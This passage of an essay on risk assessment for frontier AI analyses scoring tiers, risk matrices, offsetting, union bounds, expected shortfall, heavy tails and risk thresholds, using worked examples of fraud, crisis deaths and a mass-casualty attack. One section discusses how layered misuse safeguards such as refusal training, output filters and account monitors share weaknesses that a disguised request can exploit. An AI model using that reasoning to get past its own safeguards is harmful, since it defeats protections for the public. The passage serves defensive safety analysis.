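The framework also calculates an average to help separate Tier 1 from Tier 2, but as written, the average never changes the result. Tier 1 requires a score of 1 on every dimension. An average can only reach the Tier 2 cut-off of 1.5 if at least one score is 2 or more, which already rules out Tier 1.

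The rule tends to put agents in higher tiers. Of the seven types of agent in the illustrations, four are in Tier 3, three in Tier 2 and none in Tier 1. Under the framework's own guide, a simple tool that suggests code would be in Tier 1, but in the illustration it is in Tier 2 because it scores 2 for memory and for data sensitivity.

Scoring errors also tend to push the maximum up. If an assessor had an independent 5% chance of wrongly giving a 3 on each of twelve dimensions, a harmless agent would have a 46% chance of being placed in Tier 3. Liu and colleagues list subjective scoring as a main limitation of their framework, and taking the maximum makes it more serious because one mistaken 3 is enough to put an agent in Tier 3.

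They also consider whether the rule is too restrictive. They cite ambient voice technology, which Britain's National Health Service adopted despite its high-risk features and which they credit with large efficiency gains. They answer that low scores elsewhere shouldn't offset one serious danger, and that spotting the danger early gives developers time to build safeguards. This is fairly persuasive for ARC, because a high tier brings closer monitoring, outside checks and perhaps a requirement for board approval. Placing an agent in too high a tier therefore wastes its owner's money and time. The rule would be much harsher if a single score of 3 banned the agent.

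### Why 3 × 4 has no fixed meaning

One technical advantage of the maximum is that it depends only on the order of the scores. If Liu and colleagues renumbered their three levels 1, 2 and 10, every agent would stay in the same tier, but the averages would change a lot. Using the maximum still means assuming that a 3 on one dimension is about as serious as a 3 on another.

Scores like these form an ordinal scale, which ranks things without specifying the distance between them. Finishing positions in a race, for example, show that the third runner was slower than the second, but not whether the gap was a second or an hour. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, uses the psychologist S. S. Stevens's classification of scales to explain which calculations each kind allows. Adding and subtracting require equal distances between levels, as with degrees of temperature.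 Multiplying also requires a true zero, as with weight or probability.

Many organisations multiply ordinal scores even though the products don't measure an amount of risk. Suppose a safety team rates likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two. A risk with likelihood 3 and severity 4 scores 12, and a risk with likelihood 2 and severity 5 scores 10. If the team renumbers its top severity level from 5 to 10, the levels stay in the same order, so the new numbers are just as valid, but the second risk now scores 20 and ranks above the first.

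Multiplying ranks can go wrong even when the levels have exact definitions. Suppose each level on both scales is ten times the level below it. A risk rated 3 for likelihood and 3 for severity is then as large as one rated 1 and 5, but multiplying the ranks gives 9 for the first and 5 for the second. Adding them gives 6 for both, which correctly treats the risks as equal. The car industry's standard hazard analysis adds its ranks, and Krisper describes its scales as logarithmic, though he also finds the boundaries between levels ambiguous.

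A zero causes further trouble. If a scale starts at 0, multiplying can wipe out a severe risk because of one low rating.

### Risk matrices that rank risks wrongly

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other, and each cell has a colour or rating such as low, medium or high. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* gives 3 to 8 bands as typical for each axis. It allows one matrix to cover different kinds of loss if the user can express them all in common terms, such as money. Ziosi and colleagues note that the EU's AI code of practice accepts matrices for presenting risk estimates, and gives "unlikely" probability with "high" impact as an example.

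In 2008 the risk analyst Tony Cox published an influential criticism of risk matrices. He argued that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps less than 10%. Very different risks often share a cell, and sometimes the smaller risk gets the higher rating.

One of his examples, which Krisper retells, uses a matrix from a US military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks 10 pounds once a week. Both leaks arguably count as frequent, so severity decides the rating. The one-ounce leak comes out as medium and the 10-pound leak as high. But an ounce five times an hour adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the leak with the higher rating.

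Cox's most serious result concerns risks that are rarer the more severe they are, and a two-by-two matrix is enough to show it. Suppose frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, anything above 0.5 counts as high, and the two add up to 0.75 for every risk in question. The matrix rates a risk as low if both values are low, and as medium if one is high.

| Frequency | Severity | Matrix rating | Frequency × severity |
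|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.40 | Low | 0.14 |
| 0.15 | 0.60 | Medium | 0.09 |

Every medium risk on that line has a product below 0.125 and every low risk has one above it, so the matrix gets every comparison between the two ratings backwards. A random ranking would do better, as the management blog Eight to Late (2009) explains in its account of Cox's proof.

The pattern is common in practice. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) point out in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* that organisations work hardest to prevent the most serious hazards, which makes those hazards rarer. The example developer's B and C also fit the pattern.

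Cox also set out conditions for a sensible matrix. Every risk with the top rating should be larger than every risk with the bottom rating. A small change in likelihood or severity shouldn't move a risk straight from the bottom rating to the top. Risks with the same rating should be roughly the same size. Krisper reports that, with three ratings and evenly spaced scales, only one colouring of a 3 × 3 or 4 × 4 grid satisfies these conditions, and only two colourings of a 5 × 5 grid do. Even in these grids, a risk with a middle rating can be larger than one with the top rating.

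### The case for keeping matrices

Users of matrices have replied that Cox's examples are unusually bad designs. Julian Talbot, a risk management practitioner, accepts that the criticisms apply to badly designed matrices but points out that people rarely use a 2 × 2 grid. Talbot (2018) had earlier argued that matrices prompt useful discussion, bring some consistency to ratings and direct decision-makers' attention to the largest risks.

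Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's criticism on infections that patients can catch from blood transfusions, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. The more severe infections were much rarer, as Cox's argument requires. Even so, the matrix ranked the actual infections correctly, since those it rated medium had higher calculated risks than those it rated low. The researchers got a wrong ranking only by inventing further data points that fitted the same trend. The matrix was much worse at showing the size of a risk, since risks in its low category differed by a factor of 1,000.

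This is only partly reassuring. The test covered twelve infections, and the researchers chose the severity values themselves, from 10 for the mildest infections to 100,000 for HIV. They conclude that organisations should keep using matrices to inform decisions, but shouldn't base a decision on a cell's colour alone.

Krisper would replace matrices with ranges and simulations like those the weapons team used for C. These are better when a team already has estimates. A matrix can be a reasonable way to start discussing a risk that nobody has yet tried to estimate, provided its bands have numerical definitions the team can check later.

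Vatanpour and colleagues quote an ISO standard's warning that users can't combine the risks in a matrix, because no set number of low risks equals a medium one. This limitation matters especially to a board, since a chart with 30 green cells might represent a small total risk or a very large one.

### Does one unacceptable risk make the whole model unacceptable?

Suppose a developer has estimated every risk properly, and all but one are within their limits. Ziosi and colleagues list whether that one risk should make the whole model unacceptable as an open problem, partly because risks can affect one another.

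Some traditional risk management allows offsetting under a principle called "globally at least equivalent", which lets an organisation accept an increase in one risk if it achieves an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. Suppose a change to the example developer's model would raise deaths under B from 20 to 24 a year and cut expected deaths under C from 10 to 4. Total expected deaths would fall from 30 to 28, so the principle would permit the change. But if the board had set a limit of 20 deaths a year for B, a veto would forbid it.

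The argument for offsetting is that the veto would lead to two more expected deaths a year. But the four extra deaths under B are close to certain, while the six that the change would prevent under C come from an estimate that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the true number of deaths under C were a tenth of the estimate, the change would prevent 0.6 deaths and cause 4. The extra deaths would also be among people in crisis, who may gain very little from the reduction in C. A board that allows offsetting should at least require the reduction to be as well supported as the increase.

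A veto's result depends on how the developer defines each risk. If the limit for each kind of fraud were $150 million a year, A would fail at $200 million, but the developer could split it into two kinds of $100 million each, and both would pass. A veto also misses risks that are acceptable individually but not together. Ten risks that each caused 15 deaths a year would all pass a limit of 20, even though together they would cause 150.

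Part of the disagreement is about what a limit means. If the board has decided that nothing could justify exceeding it, one breach is enough to reject the model. If a breach is only a signal to investigate, rejecting the model automatically would be an overreaction.

The most defensible approach is probably to set a limit for each serious risk and another for the total, and to fix the categories before anyone sees the results. The limit on the total would catch smaller risks that add up to a large one, and the separate limits would stop an improvement in one risk from offsetting any number of deaths from another. Harms that can't be measured in the same unit as the rest, such as violated rights, would stay outside the total.

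## Linked risks and rare catastrophes

To apply a limit on total risk, the developer has to calculate the total. It can always add its teams' expected tolls if they are in the same unit, but adding probabilities, bad-year figures or severity scores generally doesn't give the correct total.

### Which figures add up

The example developer can add the expected tolls of B (deaths after crisis conversations) and C (the mass-casualty attack) even if the two are linked, as long as each estimate accounts for the link. An attack might leave many survivors in crisis, which would increase deaths under B that year. If the mental health team estimated B assuming no attack, the sum would be too low.

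Probabilities are harder to combine. Suppose filters protect against A, B and C, and each area's filter has a 1% chance of failing in a given year.

| Arrangement | At least one area fails | All three fail |
|---|---|---|
| Three filters that never fail in the same year | 3% | Never |
| Three independent filters | 2.97% | 1 in a million |
| One filter for all three areas | 1% | 1 in 100 |

The expected number of failures is 0.03 a year in every row, but the chance of losing all three protections at once ranges from zero to 1%. A company that saves money by using one filter everywhere will have failures in fewer years, but they will be much worse because all three protections can fail together.

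The sum of the probabilities is still useful as a ceiling. For any events with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

chance that at least one happens ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

The chance that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their separate chances. Mathematicians call this the union bound. It holds however the events are linked, because overlap between them only lowers the true figure. If the weapons team listed ten kinds of mass-casualty attack and gave each a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one would be between 1 in 100,000, the chance of any single kind, and 1 in 10,000, the sum of all ten. The board could rely on that range without knowing how the attacks are related, as long as the ten estimates were right.

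The bound covers only the events on the list, and it is useless for common ones, since five events with a 30% chance each give a ceiling of 150%. It also limits only the chance that at least one event happens, so it doesn't show how likely several are to happen together.

Severity scores can't be added together. In the six-level table from Wisakanto and colleagues, a harm that causes 20 deaths is level 2. Two such harms cause 40 deaths, which is still level 2, although adding their scores would give 4. It would take 35 such harms to reach level 3.

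### Three safeguards with a shared weakness

Most developers protect against serious misuse with several safeguards, so that one can stop what another misses. Engineers call this defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that AI safety needs it because no single technique is reliable enough, and notes that OpenAI lists it among its core principles. How much defence in depth helps depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

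Suppose the example developer has three safeguards against weapons requests: refusal training, a filter on the model's answers and a monitor that flags suspicious accounts. Each misses 1% of attacks. If they fail independently, all three miss the same attack with probability

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or once in a million. Now suppose that 10% of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that defeats all three, such as a way of disguising a request that none of them recognises. The shared cause alone lets through 10% of 1%, or 0.1% of attacks. The rest of the calculation barely matters:

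0.001 + 0.999 × 0.009³ ≈ 0.001

The safeguards fail together about once in a thousand attacks, a thousand times as often as the developer would have calculated by multiplying.

| Safeguards | Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|
| Three | None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Three | 1% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Three | 10% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Two | 10% | About 1 in 925 |
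| Four | 10% | About 1 in 1,000 |

When 10% of failures are shared, a third safeguard adds very little protection and a fourth adds almost none. Cutting the shared portion from 10% to 1% makes the combined safeguards ten times safer. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, similarly notes that even a small common cause can account for most of the chance that a combination of physical barriers fails.

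This calculation uses reliability engineers' beta factor model. It assumes that the common cause defeats every component in the group, which PTC's software manual *Beta Factor Model* describes as the most basic approach. If some disguises fool two of the safeguards but not the third, the true chance of total failure is lower than calculated. The 10% is also invented, and it is hard to replace with a measurement.

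The nuclear industry has tried for decades to estimate how often similar components fail together. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Idaho National Laboratory does this for the US nuclear regulator. For a group of similar components, analysts calculate the fraction of failure events in which two, three or more components failed from the same cause. In one category of motor-driven pump failures, about 1.1% of events in a pair disabled both pumps. Among failures with environmental causes, such as fire or debris, the fraction was 3.5%. The fractions also differ widely between pumps, valves and strainers, so a figure for one kind of component is a poor estimate for another.

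Even this industry is running short of data. Its database has 164 common-cause events for 1997 to 2001 but only 13 for 2017 to 2020, and only two of those were complete failures. Ma and colleagues expect the estimates to become steadily harder to make. The example developer would start without such a database and would face attackers who deliberately look for the shared weakness.

Some evidence suggests that AI safeguards share more weaknesses than pumps do. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) discusses an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who tested whether programs written separately to the same specification would fail on different inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs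 written by AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages, and again found substantial overlap in the failures. Other research found that models' errors become more alike as they become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it.

Those experiments tested code and judgements, so they don't provide a shared fraction for filters and monitors. But a developer shouldn't assume that its filter and monitor fail independently if both are built from the model they guard. Safeguards that rely on different information would probably help. For example, a monitor that checks payment records and account history might detect an attacker whose wording gets past every language model. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* recommends the equivalent for machinery, such as protection channels that measure different physical quantities or use separate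 power supplies.

The developer can also test all three safeguards together and count how many attacks get through every one. By the rule of three, it would need about 3,000 attacks with no joint failure to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and about 3 million to support 1 in a million. A developer that claims 1 in a million after a few thousand tests is therefore assuming that the safeguards fail independently.

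### Abilities that are dangerous together

The separate tests for C can understate the risk even if every team does its work well. In the three-step version of the attack, a model that raised one step's chance of success from 10% to 15% added 10 deaths a year, while one that raised all three added 47.5. If three teams each tested one step and assumed that the model didn't help with the others, each would report 10 added deaths a year. Their sum would be 30, not 47.5, because each improvement increases the effect of the others.

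Adding up risks that were measured separately can miss a risk entirely. Suppose an attack has two steps that nobody can complete without AI. A model that helps with only one of them adds no risk, so two teams that each test one step could both truthfully report zero, even if the model helps with both. If the model gives an attacker a 10% chance at each step, it creates a 1% chance that the attack succeeds.

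The expected tolls of different harms still add in this case. The teams mistakenly added the effects of different abilities on a single harm. To avoid this, someone has to estimate the expected toll of the whole attack with all of the model's abilities in place.

Testing every combination of abilities isn't practical, since twenty abilities make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. A risk model narrows the list by showing which abilities belong to the same attack, but it will miss combinations that nobody has thought of, some of which may involve other companies' products. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that interactions between AI systems can be hard to predict from studying each system alone, and that features such as memory and autonomy bring new ways to fail. Giving an old model a new tool can therefore invalidate estimates that were correct before. Ziosi and colleagues list the links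 between risks as an unsolved problem in risk modeling for frontier AI.

### Harms that build up, and harms counted twice

Some systems absorb small harms until they reach a tipping point. Suppose banks can cope with 900 extra frauds a year, but above that number they stop accepting payments by phone, at a cost of $5 billion to their customers. The example developer's 200 frauds cost $200 million and are well below the tipping point. If five developers each had the same record, there would be 1,000 frauds, and the total cost would be $6 billion instead of $1 billion.

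Every developer could miss this in its own report. Compared with a world without any of these models, each developer alone adds $200 million, and the five figures sum to $1 billion. Compared with a world that already has the other four, each adds $5.2 billion, because removing any one of them would bring the number of frauds back down to 800, and the five figures sum to $26 billion. Neither sum is the industry's total, and no choice of baseline for a single company will fix that, so someone has to estimate the total directly.

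The same thing can happen inside one company, across several products or over several years. Loss of public trust may work this way too, though its tipping point is much harder to locate. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the method of Wisakanto and colleagues includes ways to represent how risks grow through accumulation and spread through society. An assessor still needs evidence of where the damage starts to accelerate, and there may be none until it happens.

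Counting a harm twice pushes the total the other way. Suppose 5 of the 20 people who die under B had just lost their savings to fraud, and the fraud team counts their deaths as a consequence of A. Adding the two teams' figures gives 25 deaths when there were 20. The correct total subtracts the overlap once:

deaths under A + deaths under B − deaths under both = 5 + 20 − 5 = 20

A developer can easily count the same harm twice if it sorts some risks by cause, such as fraud, and others by victim or place, such as people in crisis or hospitals. If five deaths were counted in two categories, a safeguard that prevented them would appear to save ten people. The developer can prevent this by assigning each harm to one category for the total and noting it in any other category where it matters.

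### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Banks have long needed to summarise how bad a bad day or year could be. Their traditional measure, value at risk (VaR), is a percentile of the possible losses. A 95% VaR of $1 million means that, 95% of the time, the loss will be no more than $1 million. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, describe the 95% VaR as the smallest loss in the worst 5% of cases. They find it strange that banks ask for this figure most often, and propose asking for the average loss in those cases instead. That average is called expected shortfall, or conditional value at risk (CVaR).

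Suppose a bank holds two independent investments, each with a 4% chance of losing 100 and otherwise no loss. For either investment alone, the 95% VaR is 0, because the loss happens less than 5% of the time. For the pair, the chance of at least one loss is

1 − 0.96 × 0.96 = 7.84%

which is more than 5%, so the 95% VaR is 100. Two investments that each seem to carry no risk have a risk of 100 when the bank holds both.

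| | 95% VaR | Expected shortfall (worst 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| One investment | 0 | 80 |
| Sum of the two separate figures | 0 | 160 |
| Both investments together | 100 | 103.2 |

For one investment, the worst 5% of cases consists of the 4% with a loss of 100 and another 1% with no loss, so the average loss is 80. For the pair, it consists of the 0.16% of cases in which both fail, with a loss of 200, and another 4.84% in which only one fails, with a loss of 100. The average loss is 103.2, well below the 160 the bank would get by adding the two separate averages.

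*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) sets out four properties that a measure of risk should have, and calls a measure with all four "coherent". Three are fairly uncontroversial. A position that can't lose money shouldn't have a positive risk, doubling a position should double its risk, and adding a fixed amount of cash should reduce the risk by that amount. The fourth is subadditivity, meaning the risk of a combination is never more than the sum of the separate risks. Expected shortfall has all four properties, while VaR lacks only subadditivity, as the pair of investments shows.

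Subadditivity matters to anyone who checks a total by checking its parts. Acerbi and Tasche give the example of a bank whose branches each hold enough capital for their own risk. If the risk measure is subadditive, the whole bank is also safe, but under VaR it may not be. An AI developer would have the same problem if twenty teams each reported that their harm was absent in 95% of years, because harm from at least one team in a given year could still be more likely than not.

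Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues (2005), in *Subadditivity Re–Examined*, weaken the case against VaR by showing that it is subadditive for the rare, large losses on most financial assets. Their simulations of such losses produced very few violations or none. The exceptions are assets whose prices hardly move most of the time but occasionally jump, such as a bond that pays steadily until it defaults. They also cite Dhaene and colleagues' objection that combining dependent risks can create extra risk, so a good measure shouldn't always be subadditive.

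For AI, a defence of VaR based on ordinary shares and currencies doesn't help much, because a risk like C has the same shape as the exceptions, with no loss in nearly every year and an enormous one otherwise. Subadditivity also doesn't protect against abilities that are dangerous together. It limits the risk from losses already in the calculation, but two abilities in combination can create a loss that neither team included.

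Expected shortfall is also harder to check than VaR, because it is an average of rare losses. A bank can check a 95% VaR by counting how often its losses exceed the figure, which should be about one day in 20. *Cutting edge*, a column for risk professionals, reports that bank regulators endorsed expected shortfall as VaR's successor but proposed to keep testing banks' models with VaR, which leaves the size of the worst losses untested. The column also mentions a possible test from Acerbi and Székely. Neither approach gives a developer much assurance about C, because a year from the worst 0.1% should occur only about once in 1,000 years.

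### A bad year at the example developer

The board might ask how many deaths the current model would cause in a 1-in-1,000 year. For simplicity, suppose B causes exactly 20 deaths every year. The model then causes 20 deaths in 99,999 years out of 100,000 and, because of C, 1,000,020 in the remaining one. The 99.9% VaR is therefore 20 deaths, the same as it would be without C.

If B's toll varied at random around 20, the figure would be about 35, but it would still not reflect C. VaR doesn't measure how bad outcomes are beyond the chosen percentile, so it would be no higher if the attack killed a billion people.

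For the expected shortfall, take the worst 0.1% of years, or 100 out of every 100,000. One of them has 1,000,020 deaths and the other 99 have 20 each:

(1,000,020 + 99 × 20) / 100 = 10,020

| Years considered | VaR | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 1% | 20 | 1,020 |
| Worst 0.1% | 20 | 10,020 |
| Worst 0.01% | 20 | 100,020 |
| Worst 0.0001% | 1,000,020 | 1,000,020 |

VaR stays at 20 until the chosen fraction falls below 1 in 100,000 and then jumps by a million, so whoever picks the percentile decides whether the board hears about C. Expected shortfall includes C in every row, but it also depends heavily on the chosen fraction. A report should therefore state the fraction beside the figure.

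The exact definition of expected shortfall also matters. Some analysts average all outcomes at least as bad as the VaR, which gives the same answer as expected shortfall when losses vary smoothly. The example developer's deaths don't vary smoothly. Every year has at least 20 deaths, so that method would average all years and give 30 instead of 10,020. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) compares several definitions and identifies one that remains coherent for any pattern of losses. That definition counts only enough of the tied outcomes to fill the chosen fraction, as the calculation above does with its 99 ordinary years.

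A director could easily misread 10,020 as a forecast. The figure averages 99 normal years with one catastrophe, and the model never kills that many people in any single year. A board would understand its position better if it saw separately that the model causes 20 deaths in almost every year and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a million more. Expected shortfall is more useful for comparing models, or for tracking one model over time, because it rises whenever C becomes more likely or more deadly. It doesn't determine how much extra weight a limit should give to large accidents.

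It also doesn't make the estimate of C's probability more reliable. The expected shortfall for the worst 0.1% would be 100,020 if the true chance were 1 in 10,000, but 1,020 if it were 1 in a million.

### Heavy tails

So far, we have assumed that C kills exactly a million people whenever it happens. Real catastrophes vary in size, and for some kinds the largest are so much bigger than the rest that they dominate the average. Statisticians call such losses heavy-tailed. Deaths in wars and epidemics vary far more than people's heights, which aren't heavy-tailed because nobody is ten times as tall as average.

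A common way to describe a heavy tail is with a power law:

chance that a loss exceeds x = (m / x)^α

Here m is the smallest loss the formula covers and α is the tail index. A loss ten times as large is 100 times less likely to be exceeded if the index is 2, but only ten times less likely if it is 1. Daníelsson and colleagues put the index for most financial assets between 3 and 5. At 1 or below, the average loss isn't finite, because the size of losses grows at least as fast as the probability of exceeding them falls. Spreading money across more investments can then stop reducing risk.

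Suppose C still has a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000, but the death toll from each attack follows a power law, with a minimum of 500,000 and a maximum of 8 billion, the world population.

| Tail index | Median attack | Average attack | Expected shortfall (worst 0.1% of years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 710,000 deaths | 1.0 million deaths | About 10,000 |
| 1.5 | 790,000 deaths | 1.5 million deaths | About 15,000 |
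| 1.1 | 940,000 deaths | 3.6 million deaths | About 36,000 |
| 1 | 1 million deaths | 5.3 million deaths | About 53,000 |

From the first row to the last, the median attack grows by about 40%, while the average attack and the expected shortfall grow more than fivefold. Experts who agreed closely about the size of a typical attack could therefore disagree widely about the expected toll. If something about the attack lowered the cap to 80 million deaths, the average would fall from 5.3 million to 3.0 million with an index of 1, but would hardly change with an index of 2. The 99.9% VaR is 20 deaths in all of these cases.

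Data could in principle show which row is right, but only after a very large number of attacks. If 25 such attacks had happened and the weapons team estimated an index of 1.1 from them, the 95% interval would run from roughly 0.7 to 1.5. Across that interval, the average attack kills from about 1.5 million to 29 million people. The team has no attacks to learn from, so its choice of tail index is an assumption, and that assumption largely determines the answer. Running more simulations would only show the consequences of the assumption more precisely.

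The team could use an index estimated from past epidemics or wars, which is better than picking one arbitrarily. But past events may not be a good basis for predicting attacks that AI makes possible, and so few of them were very large that one more could change the estimate. It seems more honest to show the board several rows of the table and explain that the evidence doesn't establish which one is right.

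The board can still compare some safeguards without knowing the index. A safeguard that halved the chance of an attack would halve C's expected toll in every row. One that limited how far an attack could spread would be worth much more if the tail is heavy, so its value depends on the index, which nobody can estimate.

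## Risk appetite: deciding how much risk to accept

The example developer's board has a rough estimate for each risk and now needs a limit to compare it with. Ziosi and colleagues treat setting the limit as part of planning, before anyone analyses the risks. Otherwise, a board that had already seen a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 for C, the mass-casualty attack, could set its limit at 1 in 50,000 so that the risk falls within it.

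### Appetite, tolerance and capacity

Risk appetite is the kind and amount of risk an organisation is willing to take to pursue its aims. Risk tolerance is the most it will accept in one stated category. Banks also use the term risk capacity, which is the most risk an institution could take before it ran short of capital or broke its legal obligations.

Suppose the example developer has $2 billion in reserves. Its capacity for financial loss is about $2 billion, the amount it could lose before failing. Its board might set an appetite of up to $300 million a year in losses on new products, with a tolerance of $50 million for lawsuits.

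Not everyone uses the words this way. ISO's vocabulary defines tolerance as readiness to bear the risk that remains after treatment, which sounds more like an attitude than a limit. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) note that some scholars distinguish between appetite, tolerance and related terms, while others treat them as mostly synonymous. Whichever word a company uses, its directors should ask for the level of risk to be stated as a number, with a unit and a time period.

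### When other people bear the losses

These terms suit an organisation that mostly risks its own money. Shareholders choose to invest, receive the profits when a risk pays off, and can sell their shares if they dislike the company's risk appetite, but a victim of C may never have heard of the developer.

Suppose the company is worth $50 billion and an attack would bankrupt it. At 1 chance in 100,000 a year, the shareholders' expected loss from C is $500,000. If each death is valued at $10 million, the expected loss to everyone else is $100 million, 200 times as much. An attack that killed ten times as many people would cost the shareholders nothing more, because they can't lose more than the company is worth. A board that based its risk appetite only on the company's losses would give C little weight.

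Making the company liable would help with smaller harms, but a company bankrupted by a million deaths couldn't compensate the families. Banking has a milder version of this problem, since depositors and taxpayers can end up paying for a bank's failure. Bank regulators therefore set minimum capital levels instead of trusting shareholders' appetite for risk.

A developer can still set a risk appetite for risks it bears itself, such as a delayed launch. For harm to outsiders, it needs a risk threshold, a limit stated in terms of the likelihood and severity of harm.

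### Limits for aircraft, nuclear sites and individuals

Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour applies to each type of failure that would prevent safe flight and landing. Regulators derived it from the accident record. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of them. To make new designs no worse, regulators allowed one serious accident from system failures per 10 million flight-hours. They then assumed that an aircraft could fail in about 100 such ways, and gave each an equal share of the total. If an AI developer sets separate limits for its risks without first choosing a total, those limits determine the total instead.

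An hourly limit allows more accidents as people fly more. If 100 types of failure each just met the limit, they would cause three accidents a year at 30 million annual flight-hours and six at 60 million. Similarly, under a limit per conversation, B, the deaths after crisis conversations, could grow tenfold without breaching the limit if use of the model grew tenfold.

Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, sets a target for new sites of no more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 100 or more people, including those who die later from radiation. If the chance is below 1 in 10 million per year, inspectors generally don't press for further improvements. Both figures apply to the whole site, so four reactors on one site share a single allowance.

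Other British limits protect individuals. The Health and Safety Executive regards a yearly chance of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. It considers a chance below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. The stricter limit for the public makes sense because workers are paid for the job and have some control over how they do it.

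To compare B with these limits, the developer has to decide who is exposed. If a million people in crisis use the model each year, 20 deaths give each of them a 1 in 50,000 chance of dying because of it, which is below the public limit. If only 100,000 do, the chance is 1 in 5,000, which is above the limit. Averaging the same 20 deaths over all 100 million users would be misleading, because someone who uses the model for spreadsheets isn't exposed to B. It would make the risk look broadly acceptable, at 1 in 5 million.

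British operators whose risk falls between the intolerable and broadly acceptable levels must still reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. They have to adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a safeguard would prevent two of B's deaths a year and cost $30 million. At $10 million a death, the benefit is $20 million, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the safeguard. Under ALARP, the developer would probably have to install it, since $30 million isn't grossly disproportionate to $20 million. It could refuse if the cost were $500 million.

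### Curves of frequency against deaths

Limits on individual risk don't distinguish between 100 people who die separately and 100 who die together. Regulators who want to make that distinction can use a frequency–number curve, or F–N curve. It shows how often accidents kill at least a given number of people. Both axes rise in factors of ten, and the limit is usually a straight line:

F(N) = k / N^a

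Here F(N) is the highest acceptable yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, k sets the overall level, and a sets how steeply the limit falls as N rises. If a is 1, accidents that are ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. If a is 2, they must be 100 times as rare. A Dutch guideline for hazardous sites sets a at 2. It allows accidents that kill 10 or more people at most once in 100,000 years, and accidents that kill 100 or more at most once in 10 million years.

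The following lines both allow an accident that kills 1,000 or more people once in a million years.

| Steepness (a) | 1 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths | 1 million or more deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Once in 1,000 years | Once in a million years | Once in a billion years |
| 2 | Once a year | Once in a million years | Once in a trillion years |

Multiplying each frequency by the number of deaths shows how the slope expresses aversion to large accidents. When a is 1, the product is 0.001 deaths a year at both 1,000 and a million deaths, so a death counts the same in either accident. When a is 2, the product at a million deaths is 1,000 times smaller than at 1,000 deaths. Whoever draws that line treats each death in the larger accident as 1,000 times as bad as a death in the smaller one.

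Few boards would choose such a large weight if asked directly. Counting each death under C as twice as bad as a death under B was enough to make C tie with the other two risks, which corresponds to a steepness of only about 1.05. The steeper line in the table also sets a looser limit on small accidents, allowing a fatal one every year.

### Applying a limit to C

Suppose the board accepts at most a 1 in a million chance per year of an event that kills more than 1,000 people. C's chance is 1 in 100,000, ten times the limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites limits for accidents with 1,000 deaths that range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. The board has chosen the most lenient of these, and C's chance is a million times the strictest.

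The board's limit also treats an attack that kills 1,001 people the same as one that kills a million. If the limit followed the first line in the table, C would exceed it by a factor of 10,000, and if it followed the second, by a factor of 10 million. No plausible refinement of the estimate would bring C below either line.

Whether C meets the simpler limit depends on which estimate of C the board uses. The weapons team's 90% range for C was 1 in 2.6 million to 1 in 3,900. C meets the limit at the low end of that range, but it is 10 times the limit at the middle guess, 71 times at the average of the simulation, and more than 250 times at the upper end.

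In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) discuss a similar choice for uplift, which is whether to compare the average or the upper end of its confidence interval with the threshold. If the interval overlaps the threshold, they recommend a larger study to narrow the interval. A larger study would only partly help with C, because no laboratory study can establish how many people will attempt an attack.

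### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Koessler and her co-authors argue that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they directly define how much harm is too much. But developers can't yet evaluate risk thresholds reliably, so the researchers recommend that a company set them first, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when it makes decisions.

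The first step for C is to work backward from the limit. With 0.02 attempts a year, a limit of one in a million allows the model to raise an attempt's chance of success by

0.000001 / 0.02 = 0.00005

or 0.005 percentage points, from 0.10% to 0.105%. If the attack has three steps with a 10% chance each and the model helps with only one, that step's chance can rise to 10.5%.

This is an increase of one-twentieth, far too small for a trial the size of the biology one to detect. The developer therefore can't conclude from a finding of no significant uplift in such a trial that C is within the limit. It would have to choose an easier capability test and argue that a model that fails it provides less than the permitted uplift.

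The limit should also reflect how much of the risk the team has examined. Raman and colleagues endorse a principle from Koessler's paper that thresholds should be stricter when an assessment covers fewer scenarios or a shorter period. If the weapons team has studied only one of ten equally likely kinds of attack, and the board's limit covers all ten, the limit for that kind should be a tenth of the board's, or about 1 in 10 million a year.

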